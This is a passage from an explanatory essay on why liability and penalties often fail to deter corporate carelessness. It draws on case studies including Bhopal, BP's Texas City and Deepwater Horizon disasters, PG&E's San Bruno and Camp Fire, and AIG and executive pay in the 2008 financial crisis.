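With a $10 billion penalty, the owner does nothing. Doubling the penalty leads it to conceal the harm, though it would buy the precautions if concealment were impossible. The public gets no extra safety and becomes less likely to learn about the leak. If concealment cost more than $36 million a year, the doubled penalty would lead the owner to buy the precautions instead.

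DuPont's behaviour fits this pattern. An in-house lawyer ran workshops on what employees should avoid writing down about PFOA. In 1991 executives refused to fund further research, deciding to "do the study after we are sued". Recipients of a 1994 memo on the chemical's effects got numbered copies and had to return them for shredding. We can't tell from one company whether a smaller threat of liability would have made it more open, but the case gives good reason to doubt that heavier penalties would have been enough. Shapira and Zingales put more weight on getting information out, including by rewarding whistleblowers.

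### Do investors and customers punish pollution?

A firm might still be careful if a scandal cost it much more in lost business than in legal penalties, but Karpoff and colleagues found in 2005 no clear loss of this kind after environmental violations. Across the 478 violations they examined, from 1980 to 2000, share prices fell by an average of 1.69% after first press reports of an allegation and 1.58% after formal charges. In the newer cases that Brady and colleagues studied, share prices fell by less, and average legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market values.

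Companies that deceive their own investors lose far more. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied firms caught misreporting their finances. When such a firm is exposed, part of the fall in its share price only corrects for the false accounts. After excluding that part, the study found that the loss from damage to reputation was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

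Shapira and Zingales describe the same contrast in a wider set of studies, where firms suffer for cheating people they do business with but not much for harming third parties. Investors who have been lied to have good reason to demand a higher return next time, but the people who drank PFOA in their tap water couldn't respond by withdrawing their business, because they had none with the company responsible.

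Sudden accidents reduce share prices. *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (Laguna and Capelle-Blancard, 2010) examined 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. It estimated how each company's shares would have moved with the wider market and attributed the rest of the change to the accident. On average, companies lost 1.3% of their value over two days, or $306 million. Losses were about $164 million larger for each death or serious injury and about $1 billion larger when there was a toxic release, although the estimate for releases ranged from $190 million to $1.82 billion. Earlier studies found larger losses in the first month after two of the best-known disasters, about 12% after the Exxon Valdez oil spill and 30% after the gas leak at Bhopal.

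These figures don't isolate the effect of reputation, because a share price can fall when investors expect lawsuits, uninsured damage, lost production or stricter regulation, as well as lost customers. The averages also hide a lot of variation, since the fall was statistically significant for only 10 of the 64 accidents when each was tested individually. The sample contains only listed companies, so it leaves out many of the small firms that bankruptcy protects most.

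Other research finds that investors care about environmental harm. Flammer (2013) found that share prices fall on news of environmentally harmful behaviour and rise on news of environmentally friendly initiatives. *Reputational Risk* (2026) reports that US companies with more environmental reputation risk were more prone to share-price crashes between 2007 and 2021. Both results are consistent with the work on environmental violations, which also found that share prices fell. They would matter for deterrence only if the losses clearly exceeded what the firms had to pay under the law, and neither result separates those legal costs from other losses.

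### Explosions are hard to hide, but neglect isn't

PFOA caused harm gradually and without any visible event, which let DuPont keep it quiet for decades. The long wait before anyone noticed the harm greatly reduced DuPont's expected penalty. When a plant explodes, the victims usually know at once whose plant it was. The owner is therefore much more likely to face a claim than DuPont was, and to face it soon, but can still delay payment by fighting the claim in court.

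The owner of a plant that explodes can hide signs of earlier neglect, such as postponed repairs or near misses (events that caused little or no harm but could have caused a disaster). Hiding them doesn't change the compensation the owner owes under strict liability, but under negligence it can determine whether the owner pays anything. At the example plant, a negligence rule deters carelessness only if a careless owner's expected penalty is above $4 billion. Since the full bill is $10 billion, the court must have more than a 40% chance of discovering the neglect. Hiding neglect also makes it harder for an inspector to order repairs in time to prevent the explosion.

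## What did industrial disasters cost the firms responsible?

The amount companies pay after industrial disasters varies enormously. Union Carbide paid $470 million for the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, while the Deepwater Horizon oil spill killed 11 and cost BP about $65 billion. Both companies neglected precautions before a disaster, as did the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and the coal producer Massey Energy. BP and PG&E each had a second disaster after paying for an earlier one.

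### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, a toxic gas called methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal. The factory belonged to an Indian company in which Union Carbide, an American firm, held just over half the shares. The factory had equipment to cool the chemical, neutralise escaping gas and burn off what was left. That night the cooling was off, the flare was out of service for repairs, and the neutralising equipment couldn't handle that much gas. The company had already bought this equipment, so it had saved only the cost of running and maintaining it. Union Carbide has long said that a saboteur started the reaction by letting water into a tank, but sabotage wouldn't explain why the safety equipment wasn't working.

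No law capped what Union Carbide might owe. But Indian courts had rarely awarded large damages for accidents, and the parent company could argue that its subsidiary was legally separate. In 1986 an American judge sent the victims' lawsuits to India, where the government soon claimed more than $3 billion on their behalf.

India and Union Carbide settled in February 1989 for $470 million, with $425 million from the parent company and $45 million from its subsidiary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India's bitter four-year fight with Union Carbide* (1989). When the Supreme Court of India (1989) gave its reasons that May, it cited 2,660 deaths and 30,000 to 40,000 serious injuries. By that count, the settlement averaged between $11,000 and $14,000 per victim. Official records now list 5,295 deaths and 568,292 injuries, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively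 ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*. Most of those injuries were less severe than the ones the court had counted, but the average across all victims is about $820.

Union Carbide's Bhopal settlement barred all future claims, so the company's bill stayed the same as the known harm grew. India's Supreme Court upheld the sum in 1991 but allowed criminal cases to go ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Court Affirms Bhopal Deal but Lifts U.S. Firm's Immunity*. India later asked for another 78.4 billion rupees, which the German broadcaster DW put at $952 million. The court rejected that request in 2023, 22 years after Dow bought Union Carbide.

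The settlement was surprisingly low given Indian law at the time. According to a summary of the case by UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency, Indian precedent tied damages to a company's capacity to pay, to make them a deterrent. Union Carbide's sales in 1984 were about $9.5 billion, roughly 20 times the settlement.

Union Carbide's other plants did not immediately become safe after Bhopal. In August 1985 a chemical leak at its factory in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people for medical treatment.

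### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack, and an idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were in or near work trailers, some of which stood 121 feet from the equipment that released the liquid. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but can't fine anyone, put the financial losses at more than $1.5 billion in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

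The stack released vapour straight into the air. A flare system, which burns the vapour off, would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe, and the refinery's owners had passed up several chances to install one:

- In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, cited the refinery because relief valves on another unit didn't discharge to a safe place. Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP, contested the citation. OSHA withdrew it two years later and never went back to check.
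- In 1993 Amoco turned down a $400 million project that would have replaced every such stack on the site, along with the sewers.
- In 2002 BP was building a flare for a different unit, and engineers asked whether to make the pipe large enough to serve the one that later exploded. A smaller pipe would save $150,000. The refinery manager told them to "bank the savings".

Connecting the unit would have cost more than the $150,000 saved on pipe, but even $15 million, a hundred times that saving, would have been worth paying to remove a 1% chance of losing $1.5 billion. The refinery also had warning of the danger, since flammable vapour had escaped from the same equipment at least eight times before, but it had investigated only three of those releases.

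Regulators had given the refinery little reason to worry about fines. In the 20 years before the explosion, ten workers died in accidents there. OSHA proposed fines of $270,255 over that period and collected $77,860, less than $4,000 a year, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007). OSHA made one planned inspection of the refinery's systems for preventing major accidents, in 1998. After the explosion, it fined BP more than $21 million, then the largest penalty in its history.

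BP's own staff had predicted an accident like this. In 2002 the refinery's new director found its equipment "in complete decline", and a follow-up study warned of a major accident. A safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that someone would be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. Yet BP's executives, who had ordered their refineries to cut budgets by 25% in 1999, asked for another 25% cut in 2004. After the first cut, the refinery reduced the number of control-room operators from two to one in the area where the explosion happened, and in 2003 it gave that operator a third unit to run.

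BP denied that budget cuts had harmed safety. Its spokesman told EHS Today, a trade magazine, that the company's own investigation hadn't named funding decisions as a root cause. The denial is hard to reconcile with an internal BP report from 2002, which blamed the refinery's problems on a decade of lower maintenance spending.

After the explosion, BP promised to get rid of all stacks of this kind and to move trailers away from dangerous units. AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists, reports that 25 of the Board's 26 recommendations to BP, regulators and industry bodies had been successfully closed by 2025. Progress at the refinery was slower. It had two more serious accidents in the summer of 2005, and in 2009 OSHA proposed a further $87 million in fines because BP hadn't done what it agreed to after the explosion.

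### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, six months after OSHA proposed those fines, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The blowout killed eleven workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

The cement at the bottom of the well had failed to seal it. BP had sent home a contractor's crew that was on hand to test the cement. A congressional committee found that the test would have cost about $128,000 and taken 9 to 12 hours. Because the rig cost BP roughly $1 million a day, the total would have been around $600,000. The test might not have revealed the fault, and BP's own criteria for the well didn't require it. The presidential commission that investigated the spill put more weight on a different test, which the rig's crew carried out but misread. It also found that many of the decisions that made a blowout more likely had saved time and money.

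The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 capped an offshore operator's liability for economic and environmental damage at $75 million per spill, but the cap didn't cover clean-up costs, and it didn't apply if the operator had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. BP said soon after the blowout that it wouldn't rely on the cap, and in 2014 a federal judge found the company grossly negligent.

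BP's estimates of what the Deepwater Horizon spill would cost it kept rising. A 2015 settlement with the federal and state governments took the total to $53.8 billion, including a $5.5 billion civil penalty that BP could pay in instalments until 2030 (Fortune, *BP to pay $18 billion to settle all federal, state claims*, 2015). That total was more than BP had earned since 2012 (MPR News, *BP to pay $18.7 billion to settle Gulf Coast oil spill claims*, 2015). A year later BP announced what it thought was a final figure of $61.6 billion. In 2018 it raised the total to around $65 billion because recent claims had cost about seven times what it expected (Bousso, Reuters, *BP Deepwater Horizon costs balloon to $65 billion*).

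Tax deductions reduced BP's Deepwater Horizon costs from $61.6 billion to $44 billion, according to Claims Journal (2016), so lower tax payments covered more than a quarter of the total. BP also avoided bankruptcy. Its finance chief called a $1.7 billion charge for the disaster in 2018 "fully manageable", according to The Energy Year's *BP in $1.7 bln Deepwater Horizon charge*.

### San Bruno and the Camp Fire

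On 9 September 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The cause was a faulty weld, which PG&E didn't know existed because its records wrongly described that stretch of pipe as seamless. The company had broken safety rules 2,425 times in the decades before the explosion, according to Insurance Journal (2015). The omitted precaution is hard to price because finding one bad weld would have meant checking many old pipes. PG&E later committed $2.8 billion to pipeline safety, but that covered far more than the section that failed.

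In 2015 California's utility regulator imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on PG&E for the San Bruno gas pipeline explosion. Nothing in the regulator's recent record would have led PG&E to expect this. The next largest safety penalty was $38 million, for a 2008 PG&E gas explosion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *PG&E gets $1.4 billion fine for gas pipeline explosion*, and the regulator imposed that one only after the San Bruno explosion. Shareholders had to pay the whole $1.6 billion, but $850 million of it went on improving the company's own gas network, as the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators fine PG&E a record $1.6 billion in San Bruno blast* (2015) reported. PG&E also paid victims hundreds of millions of dollars.

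The criminal case cost PG&E much less. A jury convicted the company of five pipeline safety violations and of obstructing the federal investigation. Prosecutors first sought $562 million, but the fine was $3 million, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. The judge said this was the most the law allowed, NBC Bay Area reported. He also put the company on probation for five years, with a monitor to check that it followed pipeline safety law.

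PG&E was still on probation in November 2018, when a worn hook broke on an almost century-old tower carrying one of its power lines. The live wire started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise, burned more than 18,000 buildings and killed 85 people. Inspectors could have found and replaced the hook, but PG&E would have had to check all of its many ageing towers.

PG&E already faced heavy liability for this second disaster, because Californian courts in effect hold utilities strictly liable for property that their equipment burns. A utility could ask the regulator to let it recover such costs from customers, and until late 2017 it had some reason to hope the regulator would agree. The regulator then refused such a request from San Diego's utility, a year before the Camp Fire.

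PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing about $30 billion in claims from the Camp Fire and earlier fires. It settled them for $25.5 billion and left bankruptcy in 2020. Individual victims were allotted $13.5 billion of the settlement, half of it in PG&E shares, so what they received depended partly on the company's later share price. PG&E also pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and paid a criminal fine of about $3.5 million, the legal maximum.

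### Upper Big Branch

In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners and injured two. It was the worst American coal mining disaster in 40 years. A small ignition of methane had spread through coal dust that the company had let build up. The usual precautions are to keep air moving through the mine, maintain the water sprays on cutting machines, and cover coal dust with crushed stone so that it can't burn. These are cheap and routine, and their main drawback for Massey was lost production time.

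Inspectors had issued more than 500 citations and orders at the mine in 2009 alone, but Massey contested many of its citations. A company that contested a citation didn't have to pay the fine until the case was over, and a large backlog of cases had built up. Contesting also helped a mine avoid tougher enforcement, because the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) counted only final citations when it decided whether a mine had a pattern of serious violations.

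The largest fine MSHA had imposed before then was $1.85 million, for a 2007 Utah mine disaster that killed nine people. Monforton (2011), a public health researcher, noted that the mine's operator had contested its citations and, more than four years later, still hadn't paid.

After the Upper Big Branch explosion, MSHA issued 369 citations and orders and imposed a record $10.8 million fine, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Labor Departments MSHA cites corporate culture as root cause*. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey by then, agreed to pay $209 million, including $80 million for mine safety and $46.5 million for victims and their families, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *UBB explosion agreement results in record penalties*. In return, prosecutors agreed not to charge Alpha, though they could still charge individuals. A jury later convicted Massey's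 former chief executive of conspiring to break safety rules.

The payment to victims averaged $1.5 million for each of the 31 miners killed or injured. At that rate, Union Carbide would have paid nearly $8 billion for the officially recorded deaths at Bhopal alone, or more than $4 billion in 1989 prices.

### What the firms could expect to pay, and what they paid

| Disaster | Precaution omitted, and its cost | Penalty in prospect | Harm | What the firm paid | What followed |
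|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, 1984 | Running safety equipment already installed; cost unclear | No cap, but Indian courts rarely awarded large sums | 5,295 deaths and 568,292 injuries in official records | $470 million | Smaller leak at a US plant in 1985 |
| Texas City, 2005 | Flare connection; $150,000 saved on pipe alone | $77,860 in fines collected over 20 years | 15 deaths, 180 injuries | OSHA fine of over $21 million; total losses above $1.5 billion | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 |
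| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Cement test; about $600,000 with rig time | Damages capped at $75 million, with exceptions; clean-up uncapped | 11 deaths, 87-day spill | About $65 billion | BP stayed solvent |
| San Bruno, 2010 | Checking old pipes; cost unclear | Tens of millions of dollars at most, on past practice | 8 deaths, 38 homes | $1.6 billion state penalty, $3 million criminal fine, hundreds of millions to victims | Camp Fire, 2018 |
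| Camp Fire, 2018 | Replacing worn parts on an old power line; cost unclear | Liability for burned property even without negligence | 85 deaths, over 18,000 buildings | $25.5 billion for this and earlier fires, $3.5 million criminal fine | Bankruptcy, 2019–2020 |
| Upper Big Branch, 2010 | Dust control and ventilation; cost unclear | Record mine fine of $1.85 million, still unpaid | 29 deaths, 2 injuries | $209 million, from the new owner | Massey had been sold |

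Fines for breaking safety rules were tiny in most of these cases. BP earned about $22 billion in 2005, so even OSHA's record $21 million fine equaled only about eight hours of profit. PG&E was making over a billion dollars a year, so its $3 million criminal fine was about one day's profit. Fines this small can't do much to make a large firm careful. Safety fines matter most in the years before an accident, because a fine for a missing flare or a layer of coal dust is then one of the few costs of carelessness that a manager sees.

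The total bill after a disaster could be far larger. Bhopal fits the theory of the earlier sections best, because Union Carbide paid late and for only a small part of the harm. BP's case fits less well, because the disaster cost the company $65 billion. With a potential loss that large, a $600,000 cement test is worth buying if it removes even a 1 in 100,000 chance of a blowout.

BP's managers couldn't have known that the figure would be $65 billion, but they could have known that the Exxon Valdez spill had cost Exxon about $4 billion. At that price, the test pays for itself if it removes a 1 in 7,000 chance of a spill. If a manager expected the $75 million cap to be the whole bill, the test would have had to remove a 1 in 125 chance. BP probably skipped such a cheap test because nobody making the decision thought a blowout was a serious possibility. BP's plan for the well had described a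 spill as unlikely. The cap may have made BP less careful, but it isn't a convincing explanation because it never applied to clean-up costs.

A heavier penalty has little effect on a firm that underestimates the risk this badly. Suppose the owner of the example plant believes an accident is one-tenth as likely as it really is, with or without the $40 million precautions. Even if the owner were certain to pay for all the harm, they would expect the precautions to save only $8 million a year. The owner would buy them only if the penalty reached $50 billion, five times the harm.

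Some people at BP saw the danger at Texas City, but their warnings had little effect on what the company measured and rewarded. Half of the refinery's bonus depended on cost and a tenth on safety. The only safety measure used for the bonus was the injury rate, which mostly reflects slips and falls and doesn't include deaths, so it can improve for years while a refinery's pipes corrode. In 2004 the refinery had three major accidents, which killed three people, but the summary that reached BP's chief executive for that year mentioned none of them and reported real progress on safety. So the manager who rejected the larger pipe had a budget to meet, even though BP as a company had strong financial reasons to prevent the explosion.

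### Why paying once didn't prevent a second disaster

BP and PG&E both spent heavily on safety after their first disasters, but mostly to prevent the same accident from happening again. PG&E's penalty paid for work on gas pipes and its court-appointed monitor was there to check them, but a power line started the Camp Fire. BP's promises after Texas City concerned stacks and trailers at refineries, while Deepwater Horizon was drilling for a separate division that did very different engineering.

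BP's history suggests this was more than bad luck. Its refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had three serious incidents in 2000, and BP's own review concluded that managers there had put short-term cost cuts ahead of safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that five years later, many BP managers, including senior executives, knew little about the lessons from Grangemouth. BP ran its businesses as separate units, each responsible for its own safety, so lessons learned in one could easily fail to reach the others.

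BP's losses from Texas City were also small compared with those from Deepwater Horizon, at about a fortieth of the eventual cost. We can't rule out that the Texas City losses made BP more careful and that it had a second disaster anyway, since a company that runs refineries and offshore wells all over the world has many more chances to have a major accident than a company with a single plant.

### Choosing cases after the event

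This section covers these four firms because each had a disaster. A company that spent $600,000 on a test and never had a blowout doesn't get an investigation report, so we can't learn from these cases how often firms neglect cheap precautions, or whether large firms neglect them more than small ones. Nor can we infer how common second disasters are from the two firms that had one, since the second disaster is part of what made them famous. The studies of Texas oil drillers and of parent companies after the Bestfoods ruling are better evidence on how liability changes behaviour, because they had comparison groups.

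Warnings also look clearer once we know what happened. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those who judged the risk in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who were told that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to take the precaution.

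The Texas City warnings are better evidence than most, because BP's staff wrote them down before the explosion. But an internal audit in 2004 found similar weaknesses across 35 BP businesses around the world, and most of those businesses didn't have an explosion. An executive reading it would have had good reason to worry about BP in general, but less reason to single out one tower at one refinery.

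The best-known story about a company putting a price on safety is partly wrong. In the 1970s several people burned to death after other vehicles hit their Ford Pintos from behind and the fuel tanks caught fire. *$11 vs. Burn Death* (1977), in the magazine *Mother Jones*, published figures from an internal Ford memo. In the memo, a change costing $11 a vehicle came to $137 million in total and prevented 180 deaths, 180 serious injuries and 2,100 burned vehicles, losses that Ford valued at $49.5 million. Many people concluded that Ford had calculated it was cheaper to pay the victims' families than to fix the Pinto. A teaching handout from AGSM, an Australian business school, gives the figures and states that "on this analysis, Ford decided not to modify the Pinto".

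Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected this account in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. Ford had prepared the memo for the federal road safety agency, which was considering a new rule on fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The memo covered the 12.5 million cars and light trucks that all manufacturers sold in a year. Its figure of $200,000 for each death was an estimate of the cost to society, based on the agency's figures, and it did not include what Ford might have to pay in court. Ford wrote the memo in 1973, more than two years after the Pinto went on sale.

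The Pinto's safety record was also more ordinary than its reputation. *Polishing up the Pinto* (Danley, 2005) reviews Schwartz's figures, which put the car's overall death rate 8.7% below the average for cars of its size in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976. Its rate of fatal accidents involving fire was 7.0 per million cars, compared with 7.3 for small cars and 6.8 for all vehicles. Its weakness was in rear-end collisions with fire, the type of crash that made it notorious. One set of figures put its death rate in those crashes about 22% above that of comparable cars, although Schwartz thought those figures were hard to interpret. The rival Chevrolet Vega had also passed rear-impact fuel tests that the Pinto failed.

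The fuel tank was a real weakness, but the memo isn't evidence that Ford weighed deaths against lawsuits and decided to accept the deaths. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, examined the original documents, interviewed people involved, and concluded that nobody at Ford had decided to sell an unsafe car. In their account, the Pinto resulted from the routine work of separate departments.

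The refinery manager was answering a question about the size of a pipe when he said "Bank the savings," and BP didn't yet know what future regulations would require. Nothing in the record suggests that he compared $150,000 with the cost of an explosion, so his answer shouldn't be read as that calculation. The documents do show that BP had reports of serious danger and kept cutting the refinery's budget.

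## Why did banks take risks that ruined them?

In 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, its rival Bear Stearns sold itself for a fraction of its former value, and the insurer AIG survived only because the US government lent it $85 billion. Shareholders in all three lost most or all of their money. Collapse was expensive for these companies, so a small expected penalty can't be the whole explanation for the risks they took. The decision-makers also had their own pay and careers to consider, and their own beliefs about how likely a disaster was.

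### What a manager stands to lose

Suppose the owner of the example plant is certain to pay for all the harm an accident does, but leaves safety to a manager. Skipping the precautions saves $40 million a year but raises expected harm by $80 million, so the owner loses $40 million a year on average. The manager's bonus is 1% of yearly profit, so skipping the precautions raises it by $400,000 in any year without an accident.

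If the plant blows up, the manager loses a job worth, say, $10 million. Skipping the precautions makes that 0.8 percentage points more likely each year, which costs the manager $80,000 on average. That still leaves the manager about $320,000 a year ahead. The manager would need to have $50 million at stake for the precautions to be worth buying. A manager who changes jobs after five years has a 95% chance of leaving before an explosion.

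Paying the manager in shares can fix this if the manager can't sell them. A manager who owned 1% of the company would lose about $100 million in a disaster, and so would buy the precautions. But investors who see an extra $40 million of profit each year can't easily see that equipment is missing. If the extra profit raises the share price, a manager who is free to sell can take the gain and leave later shareholders with the risk.

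### Disaster myopia

A manager may also honestly believe that the danger is close to zero. *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (Guttentag and Herring, 1986) defines disaster myopia as a tendency to underestimate the chance of a rare and very damaging event, and traces it to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, which gets harder as the years pass. They also treat the chance as zero once it seems low enough.

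Experience corrects this for some dangers. Floods that come once in 25 years leave a useful record over several centuries, because the landscape hardly changes. But economies change a lot between crises, so old figures are a poor guide and bankers can easily dismiss them as out of date.

For a decade, payments were interrupted on only two of about 800 foreign bond issues sold in the United States in the 1920s. By 1937, 84% of the bonds issued between 1920 and 1930 were in some degree of default. Banks again lent heavily abroad in the 1970s, and the lending again looked safe. Citibank's losses averaged 0.29% on foreign loans from 1971 to 1980, compared with 0.70% on domestic ones. The Latin American debt crisis broke out in August 1982. That December, the nine largest US international banks had loans to Mexico and Brazil alone equal to 94% of their capital, meaning the shareholders' money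 and other funds available to absorb losses.

Guttentag and Herring admit that nobody can prove disaster myopia, even after a crash, because nobody knows the true probability of a crash. A bank might have understood the odds and been unlucky. They suggest looking at whether the bank had tried to learn the odds. Banks in the 1970s routinely lent to countries without adequate figures on how much those countries already owed, which suggests they weren't weighing the risk carefully. Guttentag and Herring are also less open to the charge of hindsight because they had warned in 1980 that the risk was rising.

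Many banks made short-term loans to countries because they expected to notice trouble early enough to stop lending and get their money back. One well-informed bank might manage this, but a country that owes money to hundreds of banks can't repay them all at once.

### Competitors who ignore the risk

Suppose a bank thinks there is a 2% chance each year of a crisis in which it would lose half of what it has lent. It should charge an extra percentage point of interest to cover the expected loss. A competitor that ignores the danger can leave out the extra point and take the bank's customers. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without a crisis. During those years the cautious bank will look overpriced and badly run, and it may go out of business before a crisis comes.

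This makes caution difficult even for a manager who sees the danger. Guttentag and Herring argue that such competition reduced interest margins on international loans in the 1970s, and that banks protected their profits by holding less capital for each dollar lent. Loan officers gained influence because they brought in visible revenue, while the staff responsible for limiting risk had no comparable results to show. Loan officers' pay depended on current revenue, and many could expect to change jobs before a loan went bad.

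### AIG's credit default swaps

A small unit of AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, called AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a particular loan or bond defaults. The debt that AIG covered this way grew from $20 billion in 2002 to $533 billion in 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

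Most of the damage came from about $78 billion of these swaps, which covered bundles of debt that often included subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records). At a fee of roughly 0.1% a year, they would have earned AIG about $80 million a year. In 2007 and 2008 it wrote down the value of its swaps by about $40 billion, or several hundred years of those fees. An ordinary insurer must hold reserves to pay claims, but regulators didn't treat swaps as insurance, and AIG held very little capital against them.

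For this decision, AIG's staff relied on a model that indicated with 99.85% confidence that owners of the insured debt would never suffer a real loss, even in a downturn as bad as the worst since the Second World War. The model left out the Great Depression and covered only defaults, although many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash as security if the debt fell in price or AIG's own credit rating dropped. By September 2008 AIG couldn't meet these demands for cash, long before most of the losses on the underlying mortgages had occurred.

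AIG had seen some of the danger and stopped insuring new bundles with heavy subprime content around the start of 2006, but it kept the swaps it had already sold. Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, received about $280 million over eight years, according to a congressional committee. We can't tell how much his pay affected his judgement, but he would have earned much less if he had set aside enough money to survive a crash. AIG's life insurance companies had also invested cash they owed to others in mortgage bonds, and lost around $20 billion.

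The government took a stake of nearly 80% in AIG in return for the rescue, and its commitments to the company peaked at about $182 billion. It eventually recovered the money and reported a gain of about $23 billion, but the public had carried the risk in the meantime. Banks that held AIG's swaps on $62 billion of mortgage-related debt received the debt's full face value, so they lost nothing by buying protection from a company that couldn't pay.

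### Why lenders didn't stop it

Lenders normally have good reason to watch a bank's risks, because they lose money if it fails. They have less reason to do so when they expect the bank to be rescued. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss.

Suppose a bank has borrowed $95 billion and has a 2% chance of failing each year, and its lenders would lose 20% of their money if it failed. Lenders would want about $380 million a year in extra interest to cover that risk. If the bank took bigger gambles that doubled its chance of failure, it would have to pay another $380 million a year. But if lenders think there is a 90% chance that the government would rescue them, doubling the risk costs the bank only $38 million more a year, and lenders gain little by checking what the bank is doing.

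Even when a government rescues a firm, the shareholders can lose nearly everything, as AIG's did. The prospect of a rescue therefore encourages risk mainly by keeping borrowing cheap, which it can do even if managers don't expect to be saved themselves. It also encourages banks to take similar risks because, as Guttentag and Herring point out, a government is more likely to help if many banks are in trouble at once.

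Lenders can't be certain that the government will rescue a failing bank. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve supported JPMorgan's purchase of Bear Stearns, and Bear's lenders got their money back. Six months later the government let Lehman Brothers fail, and its lenders lost heavily.

### Did pay cause the collapse?

After the crisis, some commentators argued that pay couldn't have been to blame, because the executives had been ruined along with their firms. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, and Richard Fuld of Lehman each lost more than $900 million on paper. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, checked this argument against the firms' regulatory filings. They added up what each bank's top five executives received from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, then compared the total with the value of the executives' holdings at the start of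 that period.

| Top five executives, in January 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of holdings left after the collapse | $29 million | nothing |
| Value of holdings in 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

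Neither bank took back any bonuses. Both made executives wait five years before selling most of the shares they received as pay, but long-serving executives had older shares they could sell every year. Ordinary shareholders who held their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their investment.

The study shows that these executives could profit from good short-term results even if the bank later failed. Bebchuk and colleagues say it doesn't show that this affected their decisions. The executives kept many shares to the end, so they evidently didn't expect the collapse. The gains were also uneven. By the study's figures, Cayne ended up only about $28 million ahead over nine years, not counting his salary, a poor return for someone whose shares had been worth almost a billion dollars.

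Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied a wider sample of 98 US banks and financial firms, 95 of which had full data on the chief executive's pay and holdings. They compared each chief executive's incentives at the end of 2006 with the bank's performance from July 2007 to December 2008. If bad incentives had caused the poor performance, banks whose chief executives had more to lose should have done better.

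Banks did worse, if anything, when their chief executives had more to gain from a rise in the share price. An increase of one standard deviation in that dollar gain was associated with returns 9.6 percentage points lower. The link wasn't statistically significant when the study used the percentage of the company that the chief executive owned, so it would be rash to conclude that large shareholdings made banks fail. Larger cash bonuses didn't predict worse returns either, once the study allowed for differences such as the bank's size. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares during the crisis and the median lost $5.1 million, and more than three-quarters reported no share sales.

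These results count against the idea that chief executives knowingly wrecked their banks and got out in time, but they count less against pay as a cause of risk-taking. The study compares banks with one another, so it couldn't detect a fault in pay that nearly all of them shared. It also measures whether a chief executive's interests matched those of shareholders, who may want too much risk. If a bank has $5 of capital for every $100 of assets, its shareholders keep all the profit from a gamble but bear only the first $5 of any loss. Lenders or taxpayers bear the rest, as victims do when a judgment-proof firm has an accident. So a chief executive who served those shareholders faithfully could still have taken more risk than was good for everyone else.

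Bhagat and Bolton (2011) studied 14 of the largest US financial institutions and found that pay incentives were correlated with risk-taking, mostly agreeing with Bebchuk and colleagues. Pay probably made it easier to ignore the danger, but the evidence doesn't show how much safer the banks would have been with better contracts.

### Earnings pressure outside banking

Workplace injuries happen often enough to count, so they offer a better test of whether short-term targets reduce safety. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at US companies with how closely their profits matched analysts' forecasts. A company that only just meets a forecast has often had to make an extra effort to do so, while one that misses or easily beats it probably hasn't.

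Injury and illness rates were about 5–15% higher at companies that met or narrowly beat the forecast. These companies also had heavier employee workloads and unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which can include safety training and maintenance. The difference in injury rates was smaller where unions were stronger and where a company's insurance premiums rose more sharply after injuries. That fits the theory well, because managers seem to have cut less when injuries would cost the company more.

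This is a correlation, and companies under pressure may differ in other ways. It also concerns ordinary injuries, which were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion at Texas City. But it suggests that managers trade safety for quarterly results in industries where nobody expects a government rescue.

### Tools for making banks more careful

Regulators have several ways to change these incentives:

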